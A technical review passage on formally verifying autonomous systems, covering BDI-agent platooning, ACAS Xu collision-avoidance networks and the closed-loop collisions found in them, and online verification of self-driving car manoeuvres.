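A platoon is a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. In *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) wrote a Gwendolen agent for each follower. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle first sends a request to the leader, which signals another vehicle to open a gap. When the gap is large enough, the leader sends its agreement and the driver of the joining vehicle changes lanes manually. The agent then switches on automatic speed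 control and, once the vehicle is close enough to the one in front, automatic steering. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway, the agent returns both controls to manual and sends the request again.

Using AJPF, the team verified, for example, that a vehicle never starts to change lanes if it never believes it has the leader's agreement. They could not feasibly supply every combination of perceptions and messages, as the satellite study had, so they wrote two small automata, one for the communication and one for the vehicle's responses to commands, that produce only inputs consistent with realistic behaviour. This made the search manageable, but the result no longer covers every input that a broken radio or sensor might produce.

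AJPF cannot handle deadlines, so the team used Uppaal, a model checker for automata with clocks, to check the timing of the whole platoon. In this second model, they reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs.

A theorem connects the two checks. Let A₁ and A₂ be the agents of two vehicles, V₁ and V₂ the vehicles themselves, and C their communication. A small circle marks a simplified version: V° and C° have no time limits, and A° has no beliefs. Let φₐ be the requirements on the agents and φₜ the timing requirements. If

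- V₁° ∥ A₁ ∥ C° ⊨ φₐ
- V₂° ∥ A₂ ∥ C° ⊨ φₐ
- V₁ ∥ A₁° ∥ C ∥ A₂° ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ

then the full system satisfies both φₐ and φₜ. Kamali and colleagues sketch the proof. Removing time limits only adds behaviours: a message that had to arrive within three seconds may now arrive at any later time. What holds for all behaviours of the larger set also holds for those of the real system. In the timing check, removing the beliefs makes no difference, because the agents are assumed to reason so fast that they cause no delay.

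The theorem therefore applies only to agents that reason quickly and to requirements that don't combine beliefs with deadlines. It doesn't cover a requirement such as "within five seconds, the vehicle believes that it may leave", although a platoon might well need one. The team did not formally verify the control systems, leaving them to standard engineering analysis. They ran the verified agent code in a driving simulator and on outdoor rover vehicles.

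### Adding probabilities

An action can fail even when the agent's beliefs are correct, as when a robot drops what it is carrying. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) translates agents written in the BDI language CAN into MDPs. Each MDP includes the agent's choices between plans or intentions and the probabilities that its actions succeed or fail. PRISM and Storm can then calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of success, and return the policy that achieves the highest.

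The first example is a robot that must wrap two products and take them to storage before they decay. With a cheap bag, wrapping and moving each fail with probability 0.3, and with an expensive bag each fails with probability 0.1. The best policy uses two expensive bags and succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. If at least one bag must be cheap, the best chance falls to 0.7² × 0.9² = 0.3969. With two cheap bags it is zero, because the robot cannot meet the deadlines. The worst policy with any bags also succeeds with probability zero.

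In the second example, a rover has to do experiments at two sites, and its movements never fail. The best policy succeeds with certainty, but the worst still has a success probability of zero. The rover can drive to the first site, switch to its other task before doing the experiment, drive to the second site and switch back. CAN discards plans that have failed, so eventually the rover has no plan left for moving. This can happen without a sensor or motor fault if the programmer leaves open the order in which the agent pursues its intentions.

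False beliefs remain a problem even with these probabilities. In this model the outcome of an action is a change in the agent's beliefs, so 0.6561 is the probability that the robot ends up believing it has succeeded. It equals the probability of real success only if the robot notices every torn bag and dropped product. A designer could add perception errors to the model, but would need to know how often they occur.

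Speed is another reason to use a tool other than AJPF. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) says that AJPF's way of generating models takes a great deal of computation, and translates agents for PRISM instead. It also proposes that an agent should query the PRISM model during operation to examine the consequences of its options. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) automates both ordinary and probabilistic model checking for the agent language vGOAL, and tries them on a logistics system with three mobile robots.

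### When a neural network supplies the beliefs

Many robots now recognise objects with neural networks, whose errors are harder to describe than those of a pressure gauge. The 2025 survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* calls learned sensing in agents "underexplored" and lists only a few frameworks, which mostly identify objects.

Verification of the agent itself has changed less. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent because AJPF can check the code the agent will run. Its sample property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. If this belief comes from a network that interprets camera images, the proof still covers the agent's reasoning, but the property can hold even when the agent is in the wrong room because the network misidentified a doorway.

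One way to deal with such a network is to work backwards from the safety requirement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts with a model of everything except the network and marks the runs that violate the requirement. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that rules out these runs, meaning one that forbids no more than necessary. If the network always met this assumption, the whole system would be safe in the model. Proving that a large network always meets it is difficult, so the method uses the assumption as a monitor that checks the outputs during operation. Designers don't have to predict which images will confuse the network, but they need a correct model of how the rest of the system responds to its outputs.

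## Aircraft collision avoidance: verified networks and an unsafe closed loop

The belief-based agents chose their actions from plans that programmers had written, so a verifier could read them. The newest aircraft collision avoidance systems instead follow a policy that a computer has calculated, and one research prototype stores this policy in neural networks. Researchers have proved many properties of these networks on their own, but when two researchers analysed them together with the aircraft's motion, they found cases in which aircraft could collide.

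Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its logic as a collection of rules. TCAS assumes that the other aircraft, called the intruder, will keep its current velocity. It calculates how far apart a standard climb and a standard descent would leave the two aircraft, chooses the direction with the larger gap, and issues the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

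Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about eight if one of the two aircraft carries it. However, it raises many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one rule will affect the whole system. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a calculation.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as an MDP. The state contains the relative position and speeds of the two aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories, including "clear of conflict", which requires nothing of the pilot. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) explains that the model assigns a large negative value to a near mid-air collision and a small negative value to an advisory. A near mid-air collision occurs when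 the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The value of an advisory a in a state s is then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward or penalty. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability P, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. A computer solves these equations before any flight and stores the values in a table. In flight, the system finds the entries nearest to the current state, interpolates between them, and issues the advisory with the highest value.

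Suppose a collision scores −10,000 and an advisory to turn scores −10. In one encounter, the probability of a collision is 0.005 without a turn and 0.001 with one. The expected score is −50 for staying silent and −20 for advising a turn, so the system tells the pilot to turn. In a less dangerous encounter, the probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.0001. The expected scores are −5 and −11, so the system stays silent, although a turn would cut the risk by a factor of five. The best policy in the MDP balances collisions against alarms, so finding it doesn't prove that collisions never happen.

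The system must also allow for inaccurate sensors. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS uses a single estimate of the intruder's position and motion, while ACAS X uses a belief state of weighted samples.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS X has several versions. ACAS Xa, the replacement for TCAS, gives vertical advisories. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, which may climb less quickly, so it can also order turns. Its table needs more memory than the hardware has. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that the full solution of the Markov decision process (MDP) takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal ACAS Xu table with about one in 180 of the entries exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

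Researchers therefore trained a set of neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. These networks belong to an early research prototype, so a fault in them is not evidence of a fault in the equipment that aircraft carry. They are still a good test case because they are small, their task is clear, and verification researchers have studied them for years.

The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance and direction from the aircraft to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system selects and runs the matching network once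 a second.

### Checking one network at a time

In 2017, Guy Katz (a different Katz), Clark Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program for proving properties of these networks. Each of the 300 artificial neurons in a network calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If we knew which neurons had negative sums, the network would reduce to a linear function, which standard methods can check. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10⁹⁰. Reluplex solves the linear part of the problem first and splits it into cases only where necessary. According to Christensen and colleagues, the amount of computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

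Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the prototype. One of them requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft, the network commands a turn. If N is the network and X the set of all inputs that describe such a situation, the property is

for every x in X: the advisory from N(x) is not "clear of conflict"

X contains infinitely many inputs, so no finite number of tests could establish this. But the formula covers only one evaluation of the network for each input. It contains no equation for how the aircraft moves and nothing about what the system will command a second later.

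Networks that satisfy this property can still steer an aircraft into an intruder. Suppose the network used after a left turn always commands a right turn, and the network used after a right turn always commands a left turn. Both satisfy the property for every input. An aircraft that follows their advisories alternates between turning 1.5 degrees left and 1.5 degrees right, so it flies almost straight into the intruder.

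The ten properties are now a standard test for verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among the competition's problems. The first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 problems. The original computations took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem. The networks have 13,000 parameters each, compared with 138 million in the competition's largest network.

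A proof of this kind also depends on the correctness of the program that produced it. On the competition's main set of problems, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample.

### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property that the system exists to provide:

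A [ G ¬near_collision ]

Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is beyond the prototype's range. The own aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder flies at up to 1,200.

Their environment model favours the system. The sensors are perfect, the own aircraft obeys each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A proof of safety under these assumptions would be only a first step towards showing safety in real traffic, where sensors are noisy and reactions are slow. A collision is much stronger evidence about real traffic, because it is not unusual for an intruder to fly straight and a pilot to react promptly.

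Bak and Tran round the state before a network receives it, so that they don't have to reason about the inside of the network. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to a grid of 500-foot squares, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second, and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. A network gives the same advisory for all states that round to the same values, so running it once on those values is enough to find that advisory. The technique, called state quantisation, works for networks of any size or type because it only has to run them.

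The search starts from the collisions and works backward, which keeps the number of cells manageable. The danger zone is a circle with a radius of 500 feet, and its area is about 15,000 times smaller than the area in which the system operates. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide all the collision states into cells. By symmetry, the intruder can always be at the centre of the map, flying east. There are 4 squares for the own aircraft's position, 11 ranges for its speed and 12 for the intruder's, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories, and 2 cases for altitude (constant or changing). Multiplied together, these give 1,267,200 cells.
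2. For one cell, calculate the set of all states one second earlier from which the last advisory leads into it.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell that this set touches, and keep the parts where they would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat the calculation from the parts that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in this collision cell. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision.

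These equations of motion are simple enough for a computer to calculate each backward step exactly. The search doesn't have to enlarge the sets, as many other reachability methods do, so every collision it finds can occur in the rounded system.

The original system doesn't round, so it might behave differently. Bak and Tran therefore take a starting point from the path and replay the encounter with the original networks. If the collision doesn't occur, they halve one of the grid sizes and search again. They prove that this process must end with either a rounded version of the system that is safe or a collision in the original system.

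### Collisions within a minute

Bak and Tran usually found a collision in less than a minute, and it also occurred in the original system. In one of these encounters, the own aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft are only 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this, although the networks would probably need retraining. Another possible remedy is an extra advisory not to turn, since "clear of conflict" leaves the pilot free to turn into danger.

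A second encounter is more worrying because no collision would have happened without the system. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the own aircraft flies at 114. If both continued straight from the published starting positions, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. Instead, the network commands a right turn when the distance has shrunk to about 54,500 feet, and it keeps commanding right turns for the next 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

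This encounter doesn't violate the property about an intruder directly ahead, because the intruder comes from behind. Adding a property for intruders from behind would require knowing the right advisory, which depends on where the aircraft will be a minute later. The closed-loop analysis calculates those positions.

In a third case, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the own aircraft, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause of the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in newer networks for horizontal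 advisories. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, because these don't jump.

### What random simulations missed

Earlier researchers had tested the prototype in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with noisy sensors and realistic manoeuvres, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that such a test doesn't show whether the noise or the system caused a near collision.

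They ran their own simulations under the same ideal assumptions as their search, choosing starting states at random from the whole operating range. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude and another 100 batches with changing altitude. At equal altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude, there were only about seven collisions in all 150 million encounters. The collisions were also less varied than those from the backward search:

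| Most extreme speed in any collision found | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, equal altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft, changing altitude | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder, equal altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

Even collisions this rare matter if the system causes them, because designers can often fix the fault once they have an example, such as the encounter with the intruder from behind. No system can prevent every collision, particularly if the intruder is faster and manoeuvres badly. Developers commonly judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. By that standard, a system that prevents a thousand collisions and causes one is a great success, but the comparison doesn't separate the collisions a system caused from those it failed to prevent.

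### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore tried to prove safety for own-aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with a finer grid of 250-foot squares and speed steps of 50 feet per second. This search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no collision in the rounded system.

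The proof covers few practical flights, since 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, which is faster than airliners cruise. Just below that speed, at 964 feet per second, the original system allows a collision between two aircraft that start at different altitudes.

The proof also does not apply to the original networks, whose advisories can vary within a cell. To use the proof, designers would have to install the rounding on the aircraft as well. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, because a system with rounded inputs behaves like a large table and the loss in performance is usually small.

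Another limit is that the model checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say they could extend the analysis to continuous time by slightly enlarging the sets.

A safety proof can also work forward from the start of an encounter. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer used this method to prove safety for a simplified horizontal system with smaller networks and one fixed speed for each aircraft. Their analysis took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's backward search proved safety for the larger networks at the same speeds in 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors, or at most about two hours of processor time. However, the forward method can account for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots, which the backward search left out. The forward method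 overestimates the set of states the aircraft could reach, so a collision it reports may be a false alarm.

### Proving regions of the sky safe

To verify the vertical advisories of ACAS X, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues first proved theorems about the motion of the aircraft and left the system's table until later. Cleaveland and colleagues, who continue that work, explain that checking the table directly was infeasible because it has more than 29 million interpolation regions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases.

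They look for a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows a given advisory never has a near collision. In the simplest case, two aircraft fly level at the same altitude and approach head-on with a closing speed of *c* feet per second. The own aircraft receives an advisory to climb at at least *v* feet per second. The pilot reacts after *d* seconds and then accelerates upwards at *a* feet per second squared until the aircraft reaches the required rate.

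The acceleration lasts v/a seconds and gains v²/(2a) feet, and after that the aircraft gains v feet every second. The time needed to gain a height of h feet is therefore

T = d + h/v + v/(2a)

provided that h is at least v²/(2a). The own aircraft must be more than h = 100 feet higher before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet, so the advisory is safe if the starting distance r satisfies

r > 500 + cT

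If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, v is 25 feet per second. The ACAS X specification assumes a delay of 5 seconds and an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared. These values give T ≈ 10.55 seconds. At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the advisory is safe from any distance greater than about 11,050 feet.

A pilot who climbs faster than required gains the height sooner, so the condition covers every way of obeying the advisory. It also holds for all values of the letters that satisfy the proviso, so if a later version of ACAS X assumes a quicker pilot, engineers can insert a new value for d without repeating the proof. The published regions also cover aircraft that start at different altitudes or are already climbing.

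Once the theorem exists, engineers can check, for each state in the table, whether the advisory with the highest value keeps the aircraft within the safe region. If it does, the theorem guarantees that no near collision will follow. This check takes only arithmetic and would work equally well for advisories from a neural network. The safe region doesn't depend on how the system chooses an advisory, so it would remain valid if someone retrained the networks, but Bak and Tran would have to repeat their search.

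Changes to the model of motion itself cause more trouble because they can invalidate the proof. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, offer a partial remedy for proofs of this type. If the new model can reach only states that the old model could reach, safety carries over, and engineers only have to prove this relation between the models. The relation can fail unexpectedly, for example when engineers add a variable that nothing else in the program uses. If the program tests that variable's value in a loop, the loop may stop after the first round.

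### An intruder that decides for itself

The theorem in the example assumes that the intruder flies level at a constant speed, and the earlier work on safe regions assumed that it flies in a straight line. A real intruder has a pilot, who may also try to avoid the collision and may choose the same direction. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany although TCAS had given both crews instructions.

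Cleaveland and colleagues therefore model the encounter as a hybrid game, in which two players make separate decisions and the aircraft move continuously in between. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The system issues an advisory for which the own aircraft is in the safe region.
2. The own aircraft chooses a vertical acceleration within its limits, without knowing what the intruder will do.
3. The intruder chooses its own acceleration, up to a fixed limit.
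4. Both aircraft fly on for some time, and the next round begins.

In some models the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in another it can change its horizontal direction. Safety now means that the own aircraft has a winning strategy, a way of choosing its accelerations that prevents a near collision whatever the intruder does. As in the interval models, an imaginary opponent picks the worst case, so the strategy also works when a real pilot is confused rather than hostile.

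The limit on the intruder is essential because, in the head-on example, an intruder that could climb as hard as the own aircraft could match any height the own aircraft gained, and no strategy would help. Cleaveland and colleagues assume that the own aircraft can work out the limit from the intruder's type. If the estimate is too low, the theorem doesn't apply.

The group checked its proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Some models cover a single advisory followed forever, some cover a limited time, and the most complex allow a second advisory to replace the first. In each case, the group proved that some manoeuvre avoids the collision. It did not prove that the pilot will fly that manoeuvre, or that ACAS X will issue an advisory from the safe region. To check the advisories, engineers still have to compare the table with the safe region.

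### Networks with a table of their own errors

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, return to the problem of fitting the table into a small computer. Their safety net combines a neural network with a short table of the network's mistakes. After training, they run the network on every grid point of the original table and store each point where its advisory is wrong, along with the correct advisory. In operation, the system looks in the short table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The system therefore gives the right advisory at every grid point even with a bad network, though a worse network needs a bigger table of mistakes.

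They built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points that the network gets right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Both would fit into current avionics, but the full ACAS X would need far more space. For instance, the system for turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range would multiply the number of states per network by about ten thousand for turns and about thirty for climbs and descents.

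Their guarantee is a component property, namely that the safety net agrees with the original table. If the table contains an advisory that leads to a collision, the safety net will issue it too. The agreement also holds only at the grid points. Between them, the safety net uses the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates, so the two may give different advisories. An earlier version by Damour and colleagues (2021) proved agreement across whole regions between the grid points, but only for aircraft at equal altitude and with fixed speeds. Because the newer safety net accepts a finite number of inputs, a backward search like Bak and Tran's would suit it well and would directly address whether collisions can occur.

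### What regulators accept

TCAS and ACAS X are international standards. Katz and colleagues write that whether regulators accept such a system depends heavily on validation, in which developers test it over a wide range of scenarios, including rare ones. Even a small change to TCAS requires extensive analysis before approval.

Neural networks fit badly into this process. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers, among other things, to bound how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that statistical theory usually gives bounds too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net solves the problem because they have checked every input the system can receive, so none are new. They also claim that this check meets EASA's demand to verify a network against its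 requirements. This is the developers' own reading of the guidance, and EASA was still consulting on a new version when they wrote.

Aviation standards grade software from A to E by how serious a failure would be, with A the most serious. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some learned systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, can meet the existing standards up to level C. They consider the usual verification methods insufficient for levels A and B, and warn that a wrong advisory from ACAS X could be catastrophic.

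## Self-driving cars that verify each manoeuvre before making it

The search for collisions between aircraft covered two aircraft at a time, one flying in a straight line. City traffic allows far more situations than anyone could search in advance. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff count about 10⁸² situations for ten other road users on five lanes, even if each quantity, such as position or speed, is limited to 20 values. Road tests can't cover them all either. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 440 million kilometres to show with 95% confidence that they perform better than people. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night, and the tests would have to start again after every major software change.

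Online verification does most of the proof while the car is driving. Engineers prove in advance only that a checking procedure is correct, and the car then applies it to each manoeuvre it plans, taking into account the road users its sensors detect at that moment. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives of the idea at Carnegie Mellon University. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich supported by BMW, presents a fuller version. Pek and three colleagues also published the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that year.

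Pek calls the property he proves legal safety. A planned trajectory is safe if it cannot collide with any other road user who obeys the traffic rules. For a plan that lasts h seconds, the condition is

for every t from 0 to h: O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅

O_car(t) is the area that the car may occupy at time t, and O_others(t) is the area that other road users could lawfully occupy at that time. The two areas must never overlap. This requirement rules out collisions that the car causes, but a driver behind can still deliberately run into the car.

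### Everywhere another driver could lawfully go

Most planners predict the most likely path of each road user. Set-based prediction instead computes a reachable set for each road user, which contains every position they could lawfully reach. Pek bases the rules on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted. Under these rules, drivers don't reverse in their lane, and they change only to lanes with the same direction of travel. They keep a safe distance behind the self-driving car and don't speed up while it is overtaking them. A "speeding factor", which he set to 1.2 in his tests, allows for drivers who somewhat exceed the speed limit. Pedestrians cross the road roughly at right angles, and not in front of passing vehicles.

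Suppose another car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s², and may not exceed 14 metres per second. Its possible distances from the starting point are:

| Time | Shortest distance | Longest distance, obeying the limit | Longest distance, ignoring the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| 2 s | 12 m | 26 m | 28 m |
| 3 s | 12.5 m | 40 m | 48 m |

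After three seconds, the lawful set is 27.5 metres long, not counting the car's length or sensor errors. To compute these sets quickly, the software models a car that can move more freely than a real one, which makes the sets somewhat too large and can cause false alarms.

### One planning cycle

A planner typically plans about ten seconds ahead to give a smooth ride. The sets for that far ahead would cover most of the road, so almost no plan would pass verification. Pek therefore verifies only the first part of the intended trajectory and joins to it a fail-safe trajectory, a short emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. A safe state can be driving at a safe distance behind another vehicle, or standing still where stopping is allowed, which excludes the middle of a junction.

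Each cycle proceeds as follows:

1. The software takes the detected road users, with margins for measurement errors, and computes where each could lawfully go.
2. It computes the states in which the car could remain safe indefinitely.
3. It receives an intended trajectory from the car's ordinary planner and looks for a point on it from which the car can still escape.
4. From that point it computes a fail-safe trajectory that brakes or swerves, stays clear of all the sets, and ends in a safe state.
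5. If it succeeds before the cycle ends, the car stores the result and drives the verified first part of the intended trajectory. Otherwise the car carries out the fail-safe trajectory that it stored earlier.

In one scenario from recorded Munich traffic, the car has to turn left across oncoming vehicles and a cycle lane. From 2.4 seconds after the start, the software can't rule out a collision with an oncoming car before a cyclist has passed, so the car follows a fail-safe trajectory and stops at the junction. At 5.4 seconds the cyclist has gone, a new check succeeds, and the car completes its turn ahead of the oncoming traffic.

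### Why the car stays safe from cycle to cycle

The proof shows by induction that, at the start of every cycle, the car has a stored trajectory that avoids other road users, whatever lawful movements they make, and ends in a safe state.

The invariant holds at the start because the car is parked in a safe place and its stored trajectory is to stay there. Suppose that it holds at the start of some cycle. If the new check succeeds, the car drives the verified part of its plan and has a new fail-safe trajectory to use afterwards. If the check fails, the car follows the old fail-safe trajectory. The traffic may have changed since the car computed that trajectory, but if everyone has obeyed the rules, their movements were among those in the old sets. The old trajectory is therefore still free of collisions, and the invariant holds in the next cycle too.

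The induction guarantees that runtime enforcement always has an acceptable action available, because the car never starts a manoeuvre without a verified way out of it. The same argument holds if the planner responds too late or a computer fails, provided that the stored trajectory survives in a separate memory and the car can still follow it.

As with other runtime enforcement, the planner does not have to be verified, so a manufacturer can change it freely. Pek and colleagues expect this to make certification cheaper, because only the safety software would have to be certified.

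### When another driver breaks a rule

Suppose the driver in the table ignores the speed limit, and the car's fail-safe trajectory crosses that driver's lane 44 metres ahead after three seconds. The trajectory passed the check when the lawful set ended at 40 metres, but it fails when the set extends to 48 metres.

Once the software detects a violation, it drops the broken rule for that road user only and computes a larger set. It then looks for a new fail-safe trajectory, but the induction no longer guarantees that one exists. Pek says the car then tries to mitigate the collision. He can still argue that any collision must involve a violation by another road user.

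Sometimes the software has to drop a rule before anyone breaks it. In another recorded scenario, a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then suddenly crosses the road. Pek removed the rule against crossing for this pedestrian in advance, and the car slowed down in time. He suggests that an additional program could decide when to remove a rule, but his proof doesn't cover whether it would decide correctly. Pek notes that it is usually impossible to guarantee safety if other road users may do anything, so removing all the rules for everyone would not solve the problem.

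### Tests on a track and in Munich

Pek first carried out 127 drives with a BMW 7-series on a fenced track. The obstacles were made of foam, and moving cars existed only in the computer's model of the surroundings. In some drives, the planner produced random trajectories that ignored the obstacles. The fail-safe trajectories avoided every collision, with sideways accelerations of up to 4.8 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity.

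These drives also tested whether a real car can follow the computed path. In one documented run, the car was up to 2.25 metres from its planned position along the road. Pek and colleagues allow for such deviations by enlarging the area that the car may occupy, so the proof holds only if the allowance is large enough.

To test the software in denser traffic, Pek applied it to three recorded scenarios: the left turn, the man with the phone, and a lane change. He combined it with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users, and the simulated car caused no collision. But the other road users were recordings, so they could not react to the car.

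Excluding the preparation of sensor data, the computation took 177 milliseconds on average, well within the 600 milliseconds between plans. TUM's press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles* says that the system records and evaluates sensor data "every millisecond", which is much faster than these times suggest.

A third test measured how often the software would intervene in ordinary traffic. A person drove a 17-kilometre route in and around Munich four times on a March afternoon in 2019. Afterwards, Pek ran the software on the recordings, taking as the intended trajectory whatever the driver was doing at each moment, continued for six seconds. In the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.6%. He examined each failure by hand:

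| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| Large uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | false alarm |
| Program that computes the trajectory failed | 14 | false alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | false alarm |

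More than half of the failures were therefore false alarms. In the longest one, the car would have braked from 49 to 32 kilometres per hour because another vehicle had turned into a car park that was not on the map. Adding right-of-way rules should remove many false alarms but would add another assumption about how people behave.

Pek reports that none of the 6,056 successful checks passed an unsafe situation. He judged safety by the same legal specification that the software uses, so this result can't reveal a mistake in the specification. The 1.6% intervention rate was also measured with only one human driver, who often followed other vehicles too closely. An automated planner might trigger more or fewer interventions.

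### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that engineers fix in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS at the company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and there would be no accidents if every car followed it.

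One of its rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

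Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response. The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² at most. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 ≈ 40.4 metres

If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² and everything else stays the same, the third term rises from about 55 to 73.5 metres and the minimum distance becomes 58.8 metres. A car that still keeps 40.4 metres follows the rule as programmed, but if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at 10.5 metres per second, or about 38 kilometres per hour.

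The guarantee therefore depends on knowing the road surface. Rain may also weaken the front car's braking, which would reduce the required distance, but the rear car can't rely on this because the front car may have better tyres. Pek's method has the same weakness. His planner for the Munich scenarios allowed braking at up to 8 m/s², and a car on a wet road might be unable to follow a fail-safe trajectory that requires braking that hard.

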